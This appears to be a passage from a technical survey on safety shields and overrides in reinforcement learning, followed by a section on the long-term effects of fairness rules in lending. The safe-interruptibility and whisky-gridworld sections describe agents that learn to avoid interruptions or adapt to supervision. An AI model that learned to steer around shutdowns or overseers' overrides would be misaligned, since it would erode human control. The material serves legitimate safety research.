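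The penalty was less effective with a shield that was triggered by simulations of a backup controller. Policies trained behind this shield without a penalty docked 92% of the time with it on and 34% with it off. With the penalty, the figures were 73% and 46%. In three dimensions, however, the penalised policies docked about as often without the shield (92%) as with it (89%). On the pendulum task, PPO policies trained behind the shield, with or without the penalty, did not depend on it, and by the end of training they no longer triggered it.

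Hamilton and colleagues found that policies sometimes learn to depend on the shield, and do so more often when trained with PPO than with SAC. Whether a policy became dependent also varied with the random seed, so a test of a single trained policy is weak evidence about the method.

Detecting dependence requires running the same trained policy with and without the shield. The comparison in *Learning When to Act* (2026) is harder to interpret. Its policies control a system and choose how long to wait before the next control update, with longer waits saving communication. With the override and its penalty disabled, the average wait on a pole-balancing task fell from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds, and the system strayed further from its target. The shield was evidently useful, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of the override from that of the penalty, or show how much the policy learned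 from either.

Könighofer et al. and Hamilton et al. switched the shield off all at once. Withdrawing it gradually might let a policy learn from a few small mistakes first, but neither group tested this. Hamilton et al. leave for future work the retraining of a policy after a period with the shield.

### Which action the update uses

How a policy responds to a shield depends partly on the learning algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study this with a modified-action Markov decision process. It adds one element to the ordinary decision process, a function

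$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

that gives the probability that the system executes action $a$ in state $s$ when the policy is $\pi$. Without any override, this is just the policy's own probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. A shield that blocks actions sets it to zero for the blocked ones and scales up the rest. Langlois and Everitt call $\pi$ the virtual policy and the resulting behaviour the empirical policy.

Many algorithms learn a table of values $Q(s,a)$, the estimated long-run reward of executing action $a$ in state $s$. After each step they move the estimate towards what happened:

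$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma\,V_{\text{next}} - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size and $V_{\text{next}}$ is the estimated value of the next state. The algorithms differ in how they calculate $V_{\text{next}}$. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, even if it would be overridden. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, uses the value of a single next action. With overrides, that could be an action drawn from the policy (Virtual Sarsa) or the one executed (Empirical Sarsa).

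A small gridworld shows the effect of this choice. In the original version, from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), an agent earns 50 points for reaching a piece of gold and loses 1 point per step. A flask of whisky on the direct route is worth 5 points, but after the agent drinks it, random moves override its chosen actions most of the time.

Suppose the gold is 3 steps away through the whisky and 5 steps away around it, and an agent that has drunk the whisky needs 30 steps on average. Going around is worth 50 − 5 = 45 points, and drinking is worth 5 + 50 − 30 = 25. But Q-learning assumes the agent will take the best action at every later step, so it values drinking at 5 + 50 − 3 = 52 and chooses the whisky. Empirical Sarsa uses the random moves the agent actually makes, so it values drinking at 25 and goes around.

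Langlois and Everitt ran four algorithms on a smaller version of this world. The fourth, an evolution strategy, compares whole policies by their total reward and doesn't use a table of values.

| Algorithm | Next action used in the update | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Best action | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Action drawn from the policy | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Action executed | No |
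| Evolution strategy | None, only total reward | No |

Researchers had often explained such differences by whether an algorithm learns from its own policy's actions, as Sarsa does, or can learn from any actions, as Q-learning does. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it learns from its own policy and still ignores the override. Empirical Sarsa accounts for overrides at later steps but chooses its current action as if that action could not be overridden. Langlois and Everitt also found that some learners adapt to supervision itself.

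The update also has to credit the reward to an action in the current state, and which action it credits matters just as much. Leike and colleagues describe a task in which an override replaced a move left with a move up. Their deep Q-learning agent ignored the override, as theory predicted, but only after they changed the code to credit the result to the move up, which the agent had actually made. If the update instead credits the action the agent proposed, the override becomes part of the environment, and even a Q-learning agent takes account of it. Langlois and Everitt point out that such an agent would avoid the whisky.

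When a shield changes an action, the update can credit either the action the policy proposed or the one the shield executed, but neither choice teaches the policy what its proposal would do without the shield. For example, the drone's policy might propose 3 metres per second near a wall where the shield allows only 1. If the update credits the proposal, as in the theorem by Oh and colleagues, the policy learns that proposing 3 is harmless, which is true only while the shield is on. If the update credits the executed speed, the policy gets a correct estimate for 1 metre per second but learns nothing about 3.

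An algorithm that ignores the shield therefore does not necessarily learn to be safe. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the best policy for the environment without overrides, but only if the system keeps executing every action in every state. A shield that always blocks an unsafe action breaks that condition, so the proof does not apply to the Snake agent.

### Safe interruptibility

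The question of how overrides affect learning goes back to *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016). Its example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains, a person has to shut the robot down outside and bring it in, so it earns nothing. If half of its trips end this way, a trip earns 0.5 on average, which is less than sorting earns, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The person only meant to keep the robot dry, but the shutdowns also changed which job it preferred.

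Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if its policy still converges to what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy:

$$\text{INT}^{\theta}(\pi)(a \mid s) = \theta\,I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1 - \theta\,I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

The function $I(s)$ indicates whether state $s$ calls for an interruption, $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the policy that takes over, and $\theta$ is the probability that a requested interruption actually happens. "Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions. Sarsa is not, but a simple modification makes it safely interruptible.

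One condition is that $\theta$ stays below 1 during learning and approaches 1 only in the limit, because an interruption that always happens in some state can prevent the agent from ever trying the alternatives. This is close to the opposite of fading a shield out, since the override starts out unreliable and becomes more dependable. One schedule that satisfies the proof is

$$\theta_t = 1 - \frac{c}{\log t}$$

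with $c$ between 0 and 1. At $c = 1$, the system would still skip about 7% of the requested interruptions after a million steps. A smaller $c$ skips fewer but also slows exploration. This is acceptable for a robot that might get wet, but not for one that might drive off a cliff, unless the learning happens in a simulator.

Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward is correct. If the reward leaves out the danger that the interruptions prevent, a safely interruptible agent will learn to do the dangerous thing whenever nobody interrupts it.

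### Drones that get control back

A shield that intervenes only occasionally returns control to the policy after each intervention. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) tested what happens after the policy regains control. They simulated a drone crossing a 20-by-20-metre area with ten other moving aircraft. The drone's sensor data are patchy, so the policy has a memory that summarises past observations. During an override the policy's actions have no effect, but its memory continues to update.

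The researchers flew each drone mission twice from the same starting conditions, once with an override and once without. To exclude crashes that the override caused, they dropped pairs with a collision during the override or within 15 steps of its end. With a standard policy, 15% of pairs had a later collision only in the flight with the override. In 23% of pairs, the drone failed its mission only in that flight. The standard policy had trained with overrides in up to half of its episodes, so these failures didn't happen simply because overrides were new to it.

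An override also changes the drone's position, so Conrad and colleagues tested the effect of memory separately. They copied the memory at handback from the interrupted flight into the matching uninterrupted flight, leaving the drone's position and current observation unchanged. This raised the collision rate by 4.6%. Memory therefore accounts for part of the damage, as does the changed flight path.

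One long override did more harm than several short ones. Four overrides of five steps each caused mission failures in about 30% of pairs, while a single override of 20 steps caused them in 48%. Three overrides of ten steps each caused failures in about 35% of pairs, even though they totaled 30 steps. Clearing the memory when an override ended made collisions more common, because it also erased useful information about the surrounding traffic.

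Telling the policy about the override worked better. Conrad and colleagues built three new versions of the policy that receive its last proposed action and a signal showing whether an override replaced it. The versions differ in how they combine this information with the sensor data. The best results were 74% fewer collisions after handback and 69% fewer mission failures caused by overrides, with no loss of performance in uninterrupted flights.

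Those overrides came at scheduled times, but Conrad and colleagues also tested one that works more like a shield. It could take over when another aircraft came within 2 metres, and it handed back control once all other aircraft were more than 3 metres away. In about 47% of pairs, the standard policy failed its mission only when this override was active, compared with 24% to 38% for the new versions. The new versions also did better when a person took over the steering, though only one operator took part. The simulation is two-dimensional, and Conrad and colleagues say that more training runs would make the results more robust.

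A removal test that switches the shield off for a whole episode would not reveal this problem, because the policy's memory would contain no overrides. If a shield will stay in use, engineers also need to test how the policy behaves just after each override.

### Retraining on data from behind a shield

Operators often retrain a policy on records of its own use. If a shield was active, the records contain the combined behavior of the policy and the shield, and engineers have to decide how to handle the steps where the shield intervened.

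Deleting those steps can make a risky action look safe. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is also likely to introduce a bias. Suppose a drone takes a shortcut 100 times and the shield prevents a crash on 30 of those flights. If engineers delete the 30 flights, the remaining data show 70 fast, safe trips. A policy retrained on them would learn to prefer the shortcut, and without the shield it could crash on about 30% of its flights.

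If engineers keep the steps where the shield intervened and record the policy's own proposals, the data pair unsafe proposals with safe results. Recording the shield's replacement actions instead is accurate, but some algorithms cannot learn properly from them. Hamilton and colleagues recorded the replacement actions while training policies on the pendulum task. Policies trained with SAC scored about 985 out of a possible 1,000 points whether the shield was on or off. Those trained with PPO scored 851 with the shield and 307 without it, when the pendulum fell out of bounds after an average of 65 of 200 steps. A likely reason is that PPO is designed to learn from actions chosen by its own policy. SAC's success is weak evidence for harder tasks, because by the end of training its policies almost never triggered the shield.

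Conrad and colleagues' training method gives the policy's proposals neither credit nor blame for what happens during an override, since those proposals weren't executed. But the part of the system that estimates future reward still learns from the whole flight, including the override, and the memory keeps running throughout. However, this doesn't show what the blocked actions would have done.

Information about what the blocked actions would have led to has to come from another source, such as a simulator or a period of unshielded training where mistakes do little harm. Hamilton and colleagues describe a method that adds a second record for each intervention, containing the action the shield blocked and an estimate of its reward and the next state. The policy could then learn from a crash that the shield prevented. They did not test this method, and its success would depend on the accuracy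 of its estimates near danger, where the shield has kept the system from collecting any data.

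## Can a fairness rule applied to each decision harm the group it protects?

It can, if the rule leads a bank to approve people who will probably default, and a default hurts them more than a refusal would. Liu and colleagues used a model of a single round of lending to work out when this happens.

In their model, each group $j$ has its own distribution of credit scores, and $\pi_j(x)$ is the share of the group with score $x$. An applicant with score $x$ repays with probability $\rho(x)$, which rises with the score. The bank gains $u_+$ from a repaid loan and takes a loss $u_-$, a negative number, on a default. The borrower's score changes by $c_+$ or $c_-$ in the same two cases. On average, a loan at score $x$ therefore brings the bank $u(x)$ and changes the borrower's score by $\Delta(x)$:

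$$u(x) = u_+\,\rho(x) + u_-\,(1-\rho(x)), \qquad \Delta(x) = c_+\,\rho(x) + c_-\,(1-\rho(x))$$

If the bank approves a fraction $\tau_j(x)$ of the applicants at each score, the group's average score changes by

$$\Delta\mu_j = \sum_x \pi_j(x)\,\tau_j(x)\,\Delta(x)$$

Refused applicants add nothing to this sum, because the model leaves their scores unchanged.

With or without a fairness rule, the bank maximises profit by approving applicants in each group from the highest score down, so the approval rate alone describes its policy towards a group. Liu and colleagues plot the change in the group's average score against this rate and call the result the outcome curve. The curve rises as long as the next borrowers in line gain from a loan on average, and falls after that.

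They also assume that any loan with a positive expected profit for the bank raises the borrower's expected score. This is plausible because a default can lose the bank the whole loan while repayment earns it only the interest, so the bank needs a high chance of repayment to expect a profit. If the assumption holds, a profit-maximising bank never lowers a group's average score. But it may stop lending well before the peak of the curve, so a fairness rule that makes it lend more could help the group.

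### A worked example

Suppose repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting subtracts 150, while the bank gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. For a borrower who repays with probability $\rho$, the expected score change is $225\rho - 150$ and the bank's expected profit is $5\rho - 4$. On average, a loan raises the borrower's score if $\rho$ is above 67%, but is profitable for the bank only if $\rho$ is above 80%. Group A is the disadvantaged group.

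| Chance of repaying | Profit per loan | Score change per loan | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.5 | +52.5 | 10% | 60% |
| 0.7 | −0.5 | +7.5 | 20% | 30% |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | −37.5 | 70% | 10% |

A bank that maximises profit approves only the top row, which is 10% of A and 60% of B. A's average score rises by 0.1 × 52.5 = 5.25 points, and B's by 0.6 × 52.5 = 31.5.

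If the bank approved more of A, the average would change as follows:

| Approval rate in A | Change in A's average score | Compared with profit maximisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +5.25 | The same |
| 30% | +6.75 | Better, and the peak of the curve |
| 34% | +5.25 | The same |
| 48% | 0 | Worse |
| 60% | −4.5 | Worse, and a fall in absolute terms |

Between 34% and 48%, A gains less than it would under profit maximisation, which is relative harm. Above 48%, the average falls, which Liu and colleagues call active harm.

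Now suppose the bank has to satisfy demographic parity, so both groups must have the same approval rate. The bank raises the common rate as long as the next borrowers in the two groups are profitable when taken together. If $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the groups' shares of all applicants, and $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the profits on the next loan in each group, the condition is

$$g_A\,u_A + g_B\,u_B > 0$$

If A makes up 20% of applicants, the calculation goes like this:

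- **Up to 10%:** the next borrowers in both groups repay with probability 0.9, so the bank continues.
- **From 10% to 30%:** A's next borrowers are at 0.7 and B's are still at 0.9. The sum is 0.2 × (−0.5) + 0.8 × 0.5 = +0.3, so the bank continues.
- **From 30% to 60%:** A's next borrowers are at 0.5. The sum is 0.2 × (−1.5) + 0.8 × 0.5 = +0.1, so the bank still continues.
- **Above 60%:** B's next borrowers lose money too, so the bank stops.

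At 60%, A's average changes by 0.1 × 52.5 + 0.2 × 7.5 − 0.3 × 37.5 = −4.5 points.

If A makes up 40% of applicants, the second sum is 0.4 × (−0.5) + 0.6 × 0.5 = +0.1 and the third is 0.4 × (−1.5) + 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.3, so the bank now stops at 30%. A's average rises by 0.1 × 52.5 + 0.2 × 7.5 = 6.75 points.

The same rule therefore harms A in one case and gives it the best possible result in the other, even though A's members are the same. The result switches when A makes up 25% of applicants. Below that share, the bank makes bad loans to A's members because they cost it less than losing profitable business with B. Above it, the bank meets the rule partly by refusing more of B, whose gain drops from 31.5 points to 15.75. If A is more than half of all applicants, the bank cuts B's approval rate to 10%, and A gets nothing from the rule.

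Equal opportunity is no safer in this example. In A, 58% of members would repay, and in B 80% would. The profit-maximising bank approves 16% of A's repayers and 67.5% of B's. If A makes up 20% of applicants, the most profitable way to equalise these rates is to raise A's to 67.5%. The bank then approves 62% of A, and A's average score falls by 5.4 points. If A makes up 21%, the bank instead approves 30% of A and 35% of B, and A's average score rises by 6.75 points. The outcome changes this sharply because the example has only three levels of risk.

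Liu and colleagues found that neither of the two rules is always better, since each can do harm in settings where the other helps. Equal opportunity can make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no rule. This can happen when the group is so unequal internally that the few members the bank would approve without the rule include most of those who would repay.

### Real credit scores

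To see whether such harm could occur with realistic groups, Liu and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850. They compared Black and non-Hispanic white borrowers, who made up 18% and 82% of the population. They estimated repayment chances from how often people at each score fell at least 90 days behind on a debt over the following 18 to 24 months. They assumed the same score changes as in the example above, +75 and −150.

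| Bank's loss on a default, relative to its gain from repayment | Chance of repaying at which the bank breaks even | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 80% | Lowers the average score of Black borrowers | Does not lower it |
| 10 to 1 | 91% | Does not lower it | Does not lower it |

At 4 to 1, equal opportunity had about the same effect on Black borrowers' average score as plain profit maximisation. At 10 to 1, the bank was so cautious with everyone that matching approval rates didn't lead it to make harmful loans. Liu and colleagues suggest that fairness rules may help more in such cases, because the bank's own policy then falls further short of what would be best for borrowers.

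These results show that the harmful case can arise with ordinary score distributions. They are weaker evidence that anyone has been harmed this way, because the score changes are assumptions and no bank in the study applied either rule.

### The same rule as a penalty

One might suspect that the trouble comes from imposing fairness as a rigid constraint, and that a bank would do better if fairness were part of its objective. Liu and colleagues tested this by analysing a bank that maximises

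$$\text{profit} - \lambda\,\big|\,\text{approval rate in A} - \text{approval rate in B}\,\big|$$

The solutions provably lie between the profit-maximising policy at $\lambda = 0$ and the constrained policy. With this penalty, the solution is exactly the constrained policy above some finite weight.

In the worked example with A at 20% of applicants, and with profit counted per applicant, the weight has these effects:

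| Weight λ | Approval rate in A | Approval rate in B | Change in A's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 10% | 60% | +5.25 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 30% | 60% | +6.75 |
| Above 0.3 | 60% | 60% | −4.5 |

A moderate penalty gives A its best result here, but a bank that watches only the gap in approval rates has no reason to stop there. As the bank raises the penalty's weight, the gap shrinks from 50 percentage points to 30 and then to zero. The last step harms A, even though it looks like the biggest success.

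The problem is therefore that the rule measures approval rates, which can keep rising while borrowers' scores fall once additional loans start to hurt them. Moving the same measure from a constraint on decisions into the objective does not fix this.

### Aiming at the outcome

If the purpose is to help group A, the bank could pursue that directly. Liu and colleagues propose maximising the improvement in A's average score while giving up less than a set amount of profit:

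$$\max_{\tau_A}\ \Delta\mu_A(\tau_A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{lost profit} < \delta$$

The solution is to lend to group A up to the peak of the outcome curve, or until the budget $\delta$ runs out. The calculation doesn't involve group B.

With 100 applicants, 20 of them from A, the profit-maximising bank earns 25. The outcome-based policy makes four more loans to members of A to reach the peak, at a loss of 0.5 each, which reduces profit to 23 and raises A's average by 6.75 points. Demographic parity reduces profit to 14 and lowers A's average by 4.5 points. The outcome-based policy is therefore better than demographic parity for both the bank and group A, provided that the bank knows where the peak is.

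Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, base a fairness requirement on the same idea. They limit the gap between the two groups' average scores after the bank has made its decisions. They also classify applicants by whether a loan is profitable for the bank and whether it improves the applicant's score. In the worked example, a loan to someone with a score of 0.9 is profitable and raises their score, while a loan to someone at 0.5 is unprofitable and lowers it. Applicants at 0.7 are "investment candidates", whose scores improve although the bank loses money on them.

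Limiting the gap over a single round can sharply reduce both approvals and the bank's profit. In the worked example, A can gain at most 6.75 points, while B gains 31.5 under profit maximisation. To keep the gap from growing, the bank would have to cut B's approval rate from 60% to 13% or less. Jabbari and Wang prove that in one round this requirement can cost the bank almost all of its profit, even if the two groups start out nearly identical.

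Over many rounds the cost can become small, because investment candidates who keep repaying become profitable customers. In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, lending wherever scores were likely to grow narrowed the gap and earned more than maximising each round's profit. The proofs rely on more restrictive assumptions, and one version assumes that borrowers almost never default, which is far from true of someone with a 70% chance of repaying.

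### When the bank underrates a group

All of this assumes the bank knows each applicant's chance of repaying. If it systematically underestimates that chance for the disadvantaged group, it lends the group too little, and Liu and colleagues show that fairness rules then help in more cases.

Suppose the people in A whom the bank rates at 0.5 would actually repay with probability 0.7. The bank makes the same decisions as before because it acts on its own estimates. With A at 20% of applicants, demographic parity still leads it to approve 60% of A. The rule did harm when the estimates were right, but now that they are too low it produces a gain of 0.1 × 52.5 + 0.5 × 7.5 = 9 points, compared with 5.25 under profit maximisation.

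Real lenders may underrate some disadvantaged groups and not others. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), Coots, Bartlett and colleagues compared the returns on about 80,000 personal loans made by an American online lending platform. A lender that prices risk correctly should earn about the same return on loans to each group. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, while those to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned 8.3% to 8.8%. Loans to men returned 8.3%, and those to women 9.1%.

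The audit traced these differences to errors in predicting risk. Predictions based on the lender's data were too low for Black borrowers and too high for women. Underestimated scores are therefore a reason for a fairness rule for women at this lender, but not for Black borrowers. Coots and colleagues found that including race and gender in the risk model would correct the errors, but this would violate American fair-lending law.

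The audit has limits. It covers one platform, and the platform inferred race and gender from names and other data. The lender withheld its risk score, so the researchers had to train a substitute on the same information. The repayment data also cover only people who received loans, so the researchers couldn't check how accurate the estimates were for people the lender turned away.

### A hundred rounds of lending

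Liu and colleagues' model ends after one round. In *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues extended it to 100 simulated rounds and compared a profit-maximising lender with one that also had to satisfy equal opportunity in every round.

Srinivasan reports that the equal-opportunity lender sometimes used a lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group than the profit-maximising lender did. More of that group's borrowers then defaulted, and the gap in average credit between the groups grew wider than under profit maximisation. But the disadvantaged group also received significantly more loans. Srinivasan notes that the rule could be better or worse for the group, depending on whether one measures welfare by credit scores or by loans received.

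Both measures are imperfect. A count of loans treats a loan that ends in default as a benefit, while a credit score leaves out what the borrower did with the money. A loan that paid for urgent medical treatment might have been worth taking even if it ended in default. Palit and colleagues also argue for judging fairness by social outcomes rather than current predictions. In their simulator, the lender did better on both efficiency and equity when its objective measured fairness by social outcomes.

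The simulation also confirmed Srinivasan's point that a lender can satisfy equal opportunity in every round and still violate it over all rounds combined. This happens when one group has a larger share of its reliable applicants in generous rounds than the other does. The lender's decisions can cause this difference because they change how many people in each group are likely to repay later.

### What a refusal costs

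The most serious objection to the harm result is that Liu and colleagues' model counts no loss when a bank refuses a qualified applicant, as Creager, Madras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*. The model also leaves the refused person's score unchanged, although going without a loan could cause further financial trouble.

The size of this cost can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that in the worked example each refusal lowers a score by $r$ points. The profit-maximising bank refuses 90% of A, and under demographic parity it refuses 40%, again with A at 20% of applicants. The changes in A's average score are then

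$$5.25 - 0.9\,r \quad \text{and} \quad -4.5 - 0.4\,r$$

The two are equal at $r = 19.5$. If a refusal costs more than that, A is better off with the fairness rule.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a refused application can lower a credit score, but call the effect small compared with that of a default. They also show how to add a penalty for refusal to the model. Their results still hold if, with this penalty, profit maximisation doesn't lower the group's average score, which in the worked example means a penalty below about 5.8 points. Their assumption is probably reasonable for scores themselves, but it is less convincing if the score stands for a person's finances, because a refused applicant may turn to more expensive credit. Applicants may also stop applying, as in the simulation in *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, where they opt out when they come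 to see the system as unfair.

*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses the same credit data but counts the harm of being refused a loan, and it reaches a more favourable view of fairness. In its model, a default lowers a person's credit score by 150 points and a refusal lowers it by 50. A loan then leaves people better off on average than a refusal if their chance of repaying is above 44%, compared with 67% if a refusal doesn't affect their score.

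The bank in their study minimises a weighted sum of its loss and the refusal rate in the worse-off group. The fairness weight runs from 0, where only the bank's loss counts, to 1, where only the refusal rate counts. The researchers apply each policy once, update everyone's scores, and then measure how the same policy performs on the changed population.

They found that small fairness weights were a poor choice for both sides. Below a certain minimum, there was always a fairer policy that did at least as well on the bank's loss and on the refusal rate, and better on one of them. The minimum depended on how much a repaid loan helps:

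| Points gained by repaying | Minimum fairness weight | Cut-off for Black applicants at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | About 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | About 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | About 550 |

With no weight on fairness, the cut-off for Black applicants was about 655. The bank gains from lowering the cut-off because applicants just below its break-even point cost the bank little in the first round, and those who repay return as better customers.

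This result depends on the form of the fairness term. Valdrighi and colleagues also tried penalising the difference between the groups' refusal rates, as demographic parity does. The bank then raised the cut-off for white applicants from about 600 to about 700, and its losses on this much larger group outweighed the gain from lending to more Black applicants. The bank's loss in the second round was lowest when fairness had no weight.

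The bank's performance measure can also be misleading. In another test, Valdrighi and colleagues assumed that scores never rise and fall only after a default, and they measured the bank's performance by the accuracy of its decisions. As the fairness weight increased, more Black applicants received loans and defaulted, and the group's average chance of repaying fell. The bank's accuracy still improved, because it could correctly reject people whom its own loans had made unreliable. Measuring the bank's gains and losses on loans instead showed no such improvement.

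### Acting on uncertain estimates

Anyone using the outcome curve has to estimate it, and Creager and colleagues object that Liu and colleagues take the necessary numbers as known. The chance of repayment is the hardest to estimate, because a bank sees repayment only for loans it has made. The bank therefore has the least information about people with low scores, who are the people a fairness rule would add as borrowers.

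Creager and colleagues simulated how wrong estimates affect an equal-opportunity lender over several rounds. The lender set its cut-offs using one repayment curve for everyone instead of a separate curve for each group. In a second version, borrowers' actual repayments also followed the common curve. The bank's profit changed little in either version, but the groups' average scores changed more, especially in the second. A bank that checks its model only against its profits could therefore miss errors that greatly affect borrowers.

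They also tested a measure that ignores group membership, in which a credit bureau raises every score below 600 to 600. More people from the minority group then qualified for loans. But if the bank's cut-off for the group was below 600, the group's average outcome got worse, because the higher scores had not made anyone more likely to repay.

These objections weaken the case against fairness rules more than they weaken the case for modelling the rules' effects. In this model, whether demographic parity helps or harms a group depends on the group's share of applicants, the accuracy of its scores and the harm from a refusal. A bank cannot determine any of these from its approval rates. The effect may also change over many rounds of decisions, as the population moves towards an equilibrium.

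## Do the effects of a fairness rule last, and do they survive its removal?

Most of the lending models in the previous section stop after one round. Over many rounds, a fairness rule may move a group to a new level, where it settles. Whether the group stays there after the rule ends depends mainly on whether the population could settle at more than one level without the rule.

### How decisions change who qualifies

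Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020) track each group's qualification rate in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* For a bank, this is the share of the group's members who would repay. The bank cannot see who is qualified, only a score that tends to be higher for qualified people. In each round, it sets the cut-offs that earn the most in that round, either freely or subject to a fairness rule.

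People then respond to the decision. Let $T_{yd}$ be the chance that someone is qualified in the next round, where $y$ is 1 if they are qualified now and $d$ is 1 if the bank accepts them. If the bank accepts a share $p_1$ of a group's qualified members and $p_0$ of its unqualified ones, the group's qualification rate $\alpha$ changes as follows:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = (1-\alpha_t)\big[(1-p_0)T_{00} + p_0T_{01}\big] + \alpha_t\big[(1-p_1)T_{10} + p_1T_{11}\big]$$

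At an equilibrium, the rate stays the same from round to round. Zhang and colleagues prove that at least one equilibrium exists if the cut-offs vary continuously with the groups' rates.

Being accepted can make people more or less likely to qualify next time. A loan may help the borrower qualify by paying for training or a business, but people who expect to be accepted may make less effort. Zhang and colleagues call the first the "leg-up" effect and the second the "lack of motivation" effect. In the invented example below, a strict cut-off accepts 50% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people, and a lenient one accepts 80% and 30%.

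| Chance of being qualified next round | Leg-up effect dominates | Lack of motivation dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified and refused | 10% | 40% |
| Unqualified and accepted | 40% | 10% |
| Qualified and refused | 70% | 90% |
| Qualified and accepted | 90% | 70% |
| **Equilibrium with the strict cut-off** | 39% | 65% |
| **Equilibrium with the lenient cut-off** | 58% | 54% |

The lenient cut-off raises the qualification rate by 19 percentage points in one case and lowers it by 11 in the other.

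### When the same rule narrows or widens the gap

The effect of a fairness rule also depends on why the groups differ. Scores may reflect qualification equally well in both groups, while the groups respond differently to decisions. In Zhang and colleagues' example, richer college applicants can afford more preparation after a rejection. In such cases the disadvantaged group stays behind under both demographic parity and equal opportunity, but both rules narrow the gap in qualification rates if acceptance mainly helps people become or stay qualified (the leg-up effect), and widen it if acceptance mainly makes them less motivated to do so.

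Now suppose the groups respond identically, but unqualified members of one group score lower than unqualified members of the other. If the leg-up effect dominates and a good applicant is worth enough to the institution, equal opportunity always narrows the gap, while demographic parity may narrow it or reverse it. If the two groups would have reached the same rate without any rule, either rule creates a gap between them whenever their score distributions differ.

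Zhang and colleagues tested the model on credit scores of Black and white Americans, with simulated responses in which the leg-up effect dominated. Demographic parity generally brought the groups' repayment rates closer together than equal opportunity did. This is nearly the reverse of Liu and colleagues' single-round result, probably because bad loans harm borrowers in Liu's model, whereas under the leg-up assumption even an unqualified borrower benefits from a loan.

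A second experiment, which had no fairness rule, used COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants. The decision was whether to incarcerate someone, and the rate was the reoffending rate. When incarceration made reoffending less likely, the rate never settled in 29% of the simulated cases. A high rate led to more incarceration, which lowered the rate and so led to less incarceration, which raised the rate again. When incarceration made reoffending more likely, the rate always settled.

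Both experiments start from real data but assume the responses. Zhang and colleagues warn that such responses are extremely hard to measure and that small changes in them can reverse the conclusion.

### Lifting the rule

Zhang and colleagues compare rules in cases with only one equilibrium. A temporary rule can't have a permanent effect there if the population settles at all, because the population drifts back to that equilibrium once the rule ends. In the leg-up example, a group that has reached 58% under a lenient cut-off falls to 52% one round after the bank returns to the strict one, and to 42% after five rounds.

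The result changes if the bank's choice of cut-off depends on the group's qualification rate. Suppose the bank voluntarily uses the lenient cut-off for any group with a rate of at least 50%, and the strict one for the rest. Both 39% and 58% are now equilibria. If a rule forces the bank to be lenient with a group at 39%, the rate rises to 45%, 49% and 52% over the next three rounds. If the rule ends after the third round, the bank stays lenient because the rate is above 50%, and the rate continues to rise to 58%. If the rule ends a round earlier, the rate falls back to 39%.

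Zhang and colleagues show that there is always a single equilibrium when acceptance and refusal lead to similar chances of qualifying later. A tipping point like the one at 50% can therefore occur only when the decision makes a substantial difference to a person's later chance of qualifying.

### A far-sighted lender

Williams and Kolter (2019), in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making*, found a tipping point in a lending model where the bank plans ahead. They describe each group by its average chance of repaying, $\mu$, which changes according to

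$$\mu_{t+1} = \beta\,p\,\mu_{\text{accepted}} + \nu\,(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the share of the group that gets a loan and $\mu_{\text{accepted}}$ is their average chance of repaying. The factor $\beta$ is at most 1 and allows for defaults doing more harm than repayments do good. People without a loan pull the group's average towards $\nu$, which is low in the paper's examples, so refusal is harmful in this model.

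In one example, with $\beta = 0.99$, $\nu = 0.2$ and a discount factor of 0.6, groups that start with an average of at least 76% end up at 97.6%, while those that start lower end up at 61.7%. To improve a weak group, the bank must lend at a loss for a while, and it does so only if it expects to recover the money soon enough. In this model, the gap is permanent because the bank plans ahead. A bank that considers only the current round would use the same cut-off for everyone, and the groups would converge.

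Williams and Kolter prove that a fairness rule prevents the split as long as the interest rate isn't too high. This holds for demographic parity, equal opportunity and a rule that ignores group membership. They then simulated Black and white borrowers using 301,526 credit scores:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| None | White borrowers improve a lot, Black borrowers stagnate |
| Equal opportunity | Both groups improve and converge |
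| Demographic parity | White borrowers do worse at first, then both groups end up better off |
| Same cut-off for both groups | The groups converge, but both end up worse off |

The temporary harm under demographic parity fell on the advantaged group, whereas the harm in Liu and colleagues' study fell on Black borrowers. The last row shows why convergence alone is a poor measure of success.

Williams and Kolter suggest that a rule that equalises the groups could be temporary. Once the averages match, an unconstrained bank has no reason to treat the groups differently. In their numerical example, the common average would also have to be above 76% when the rule ended, or both groups would drift down to 61.7%.

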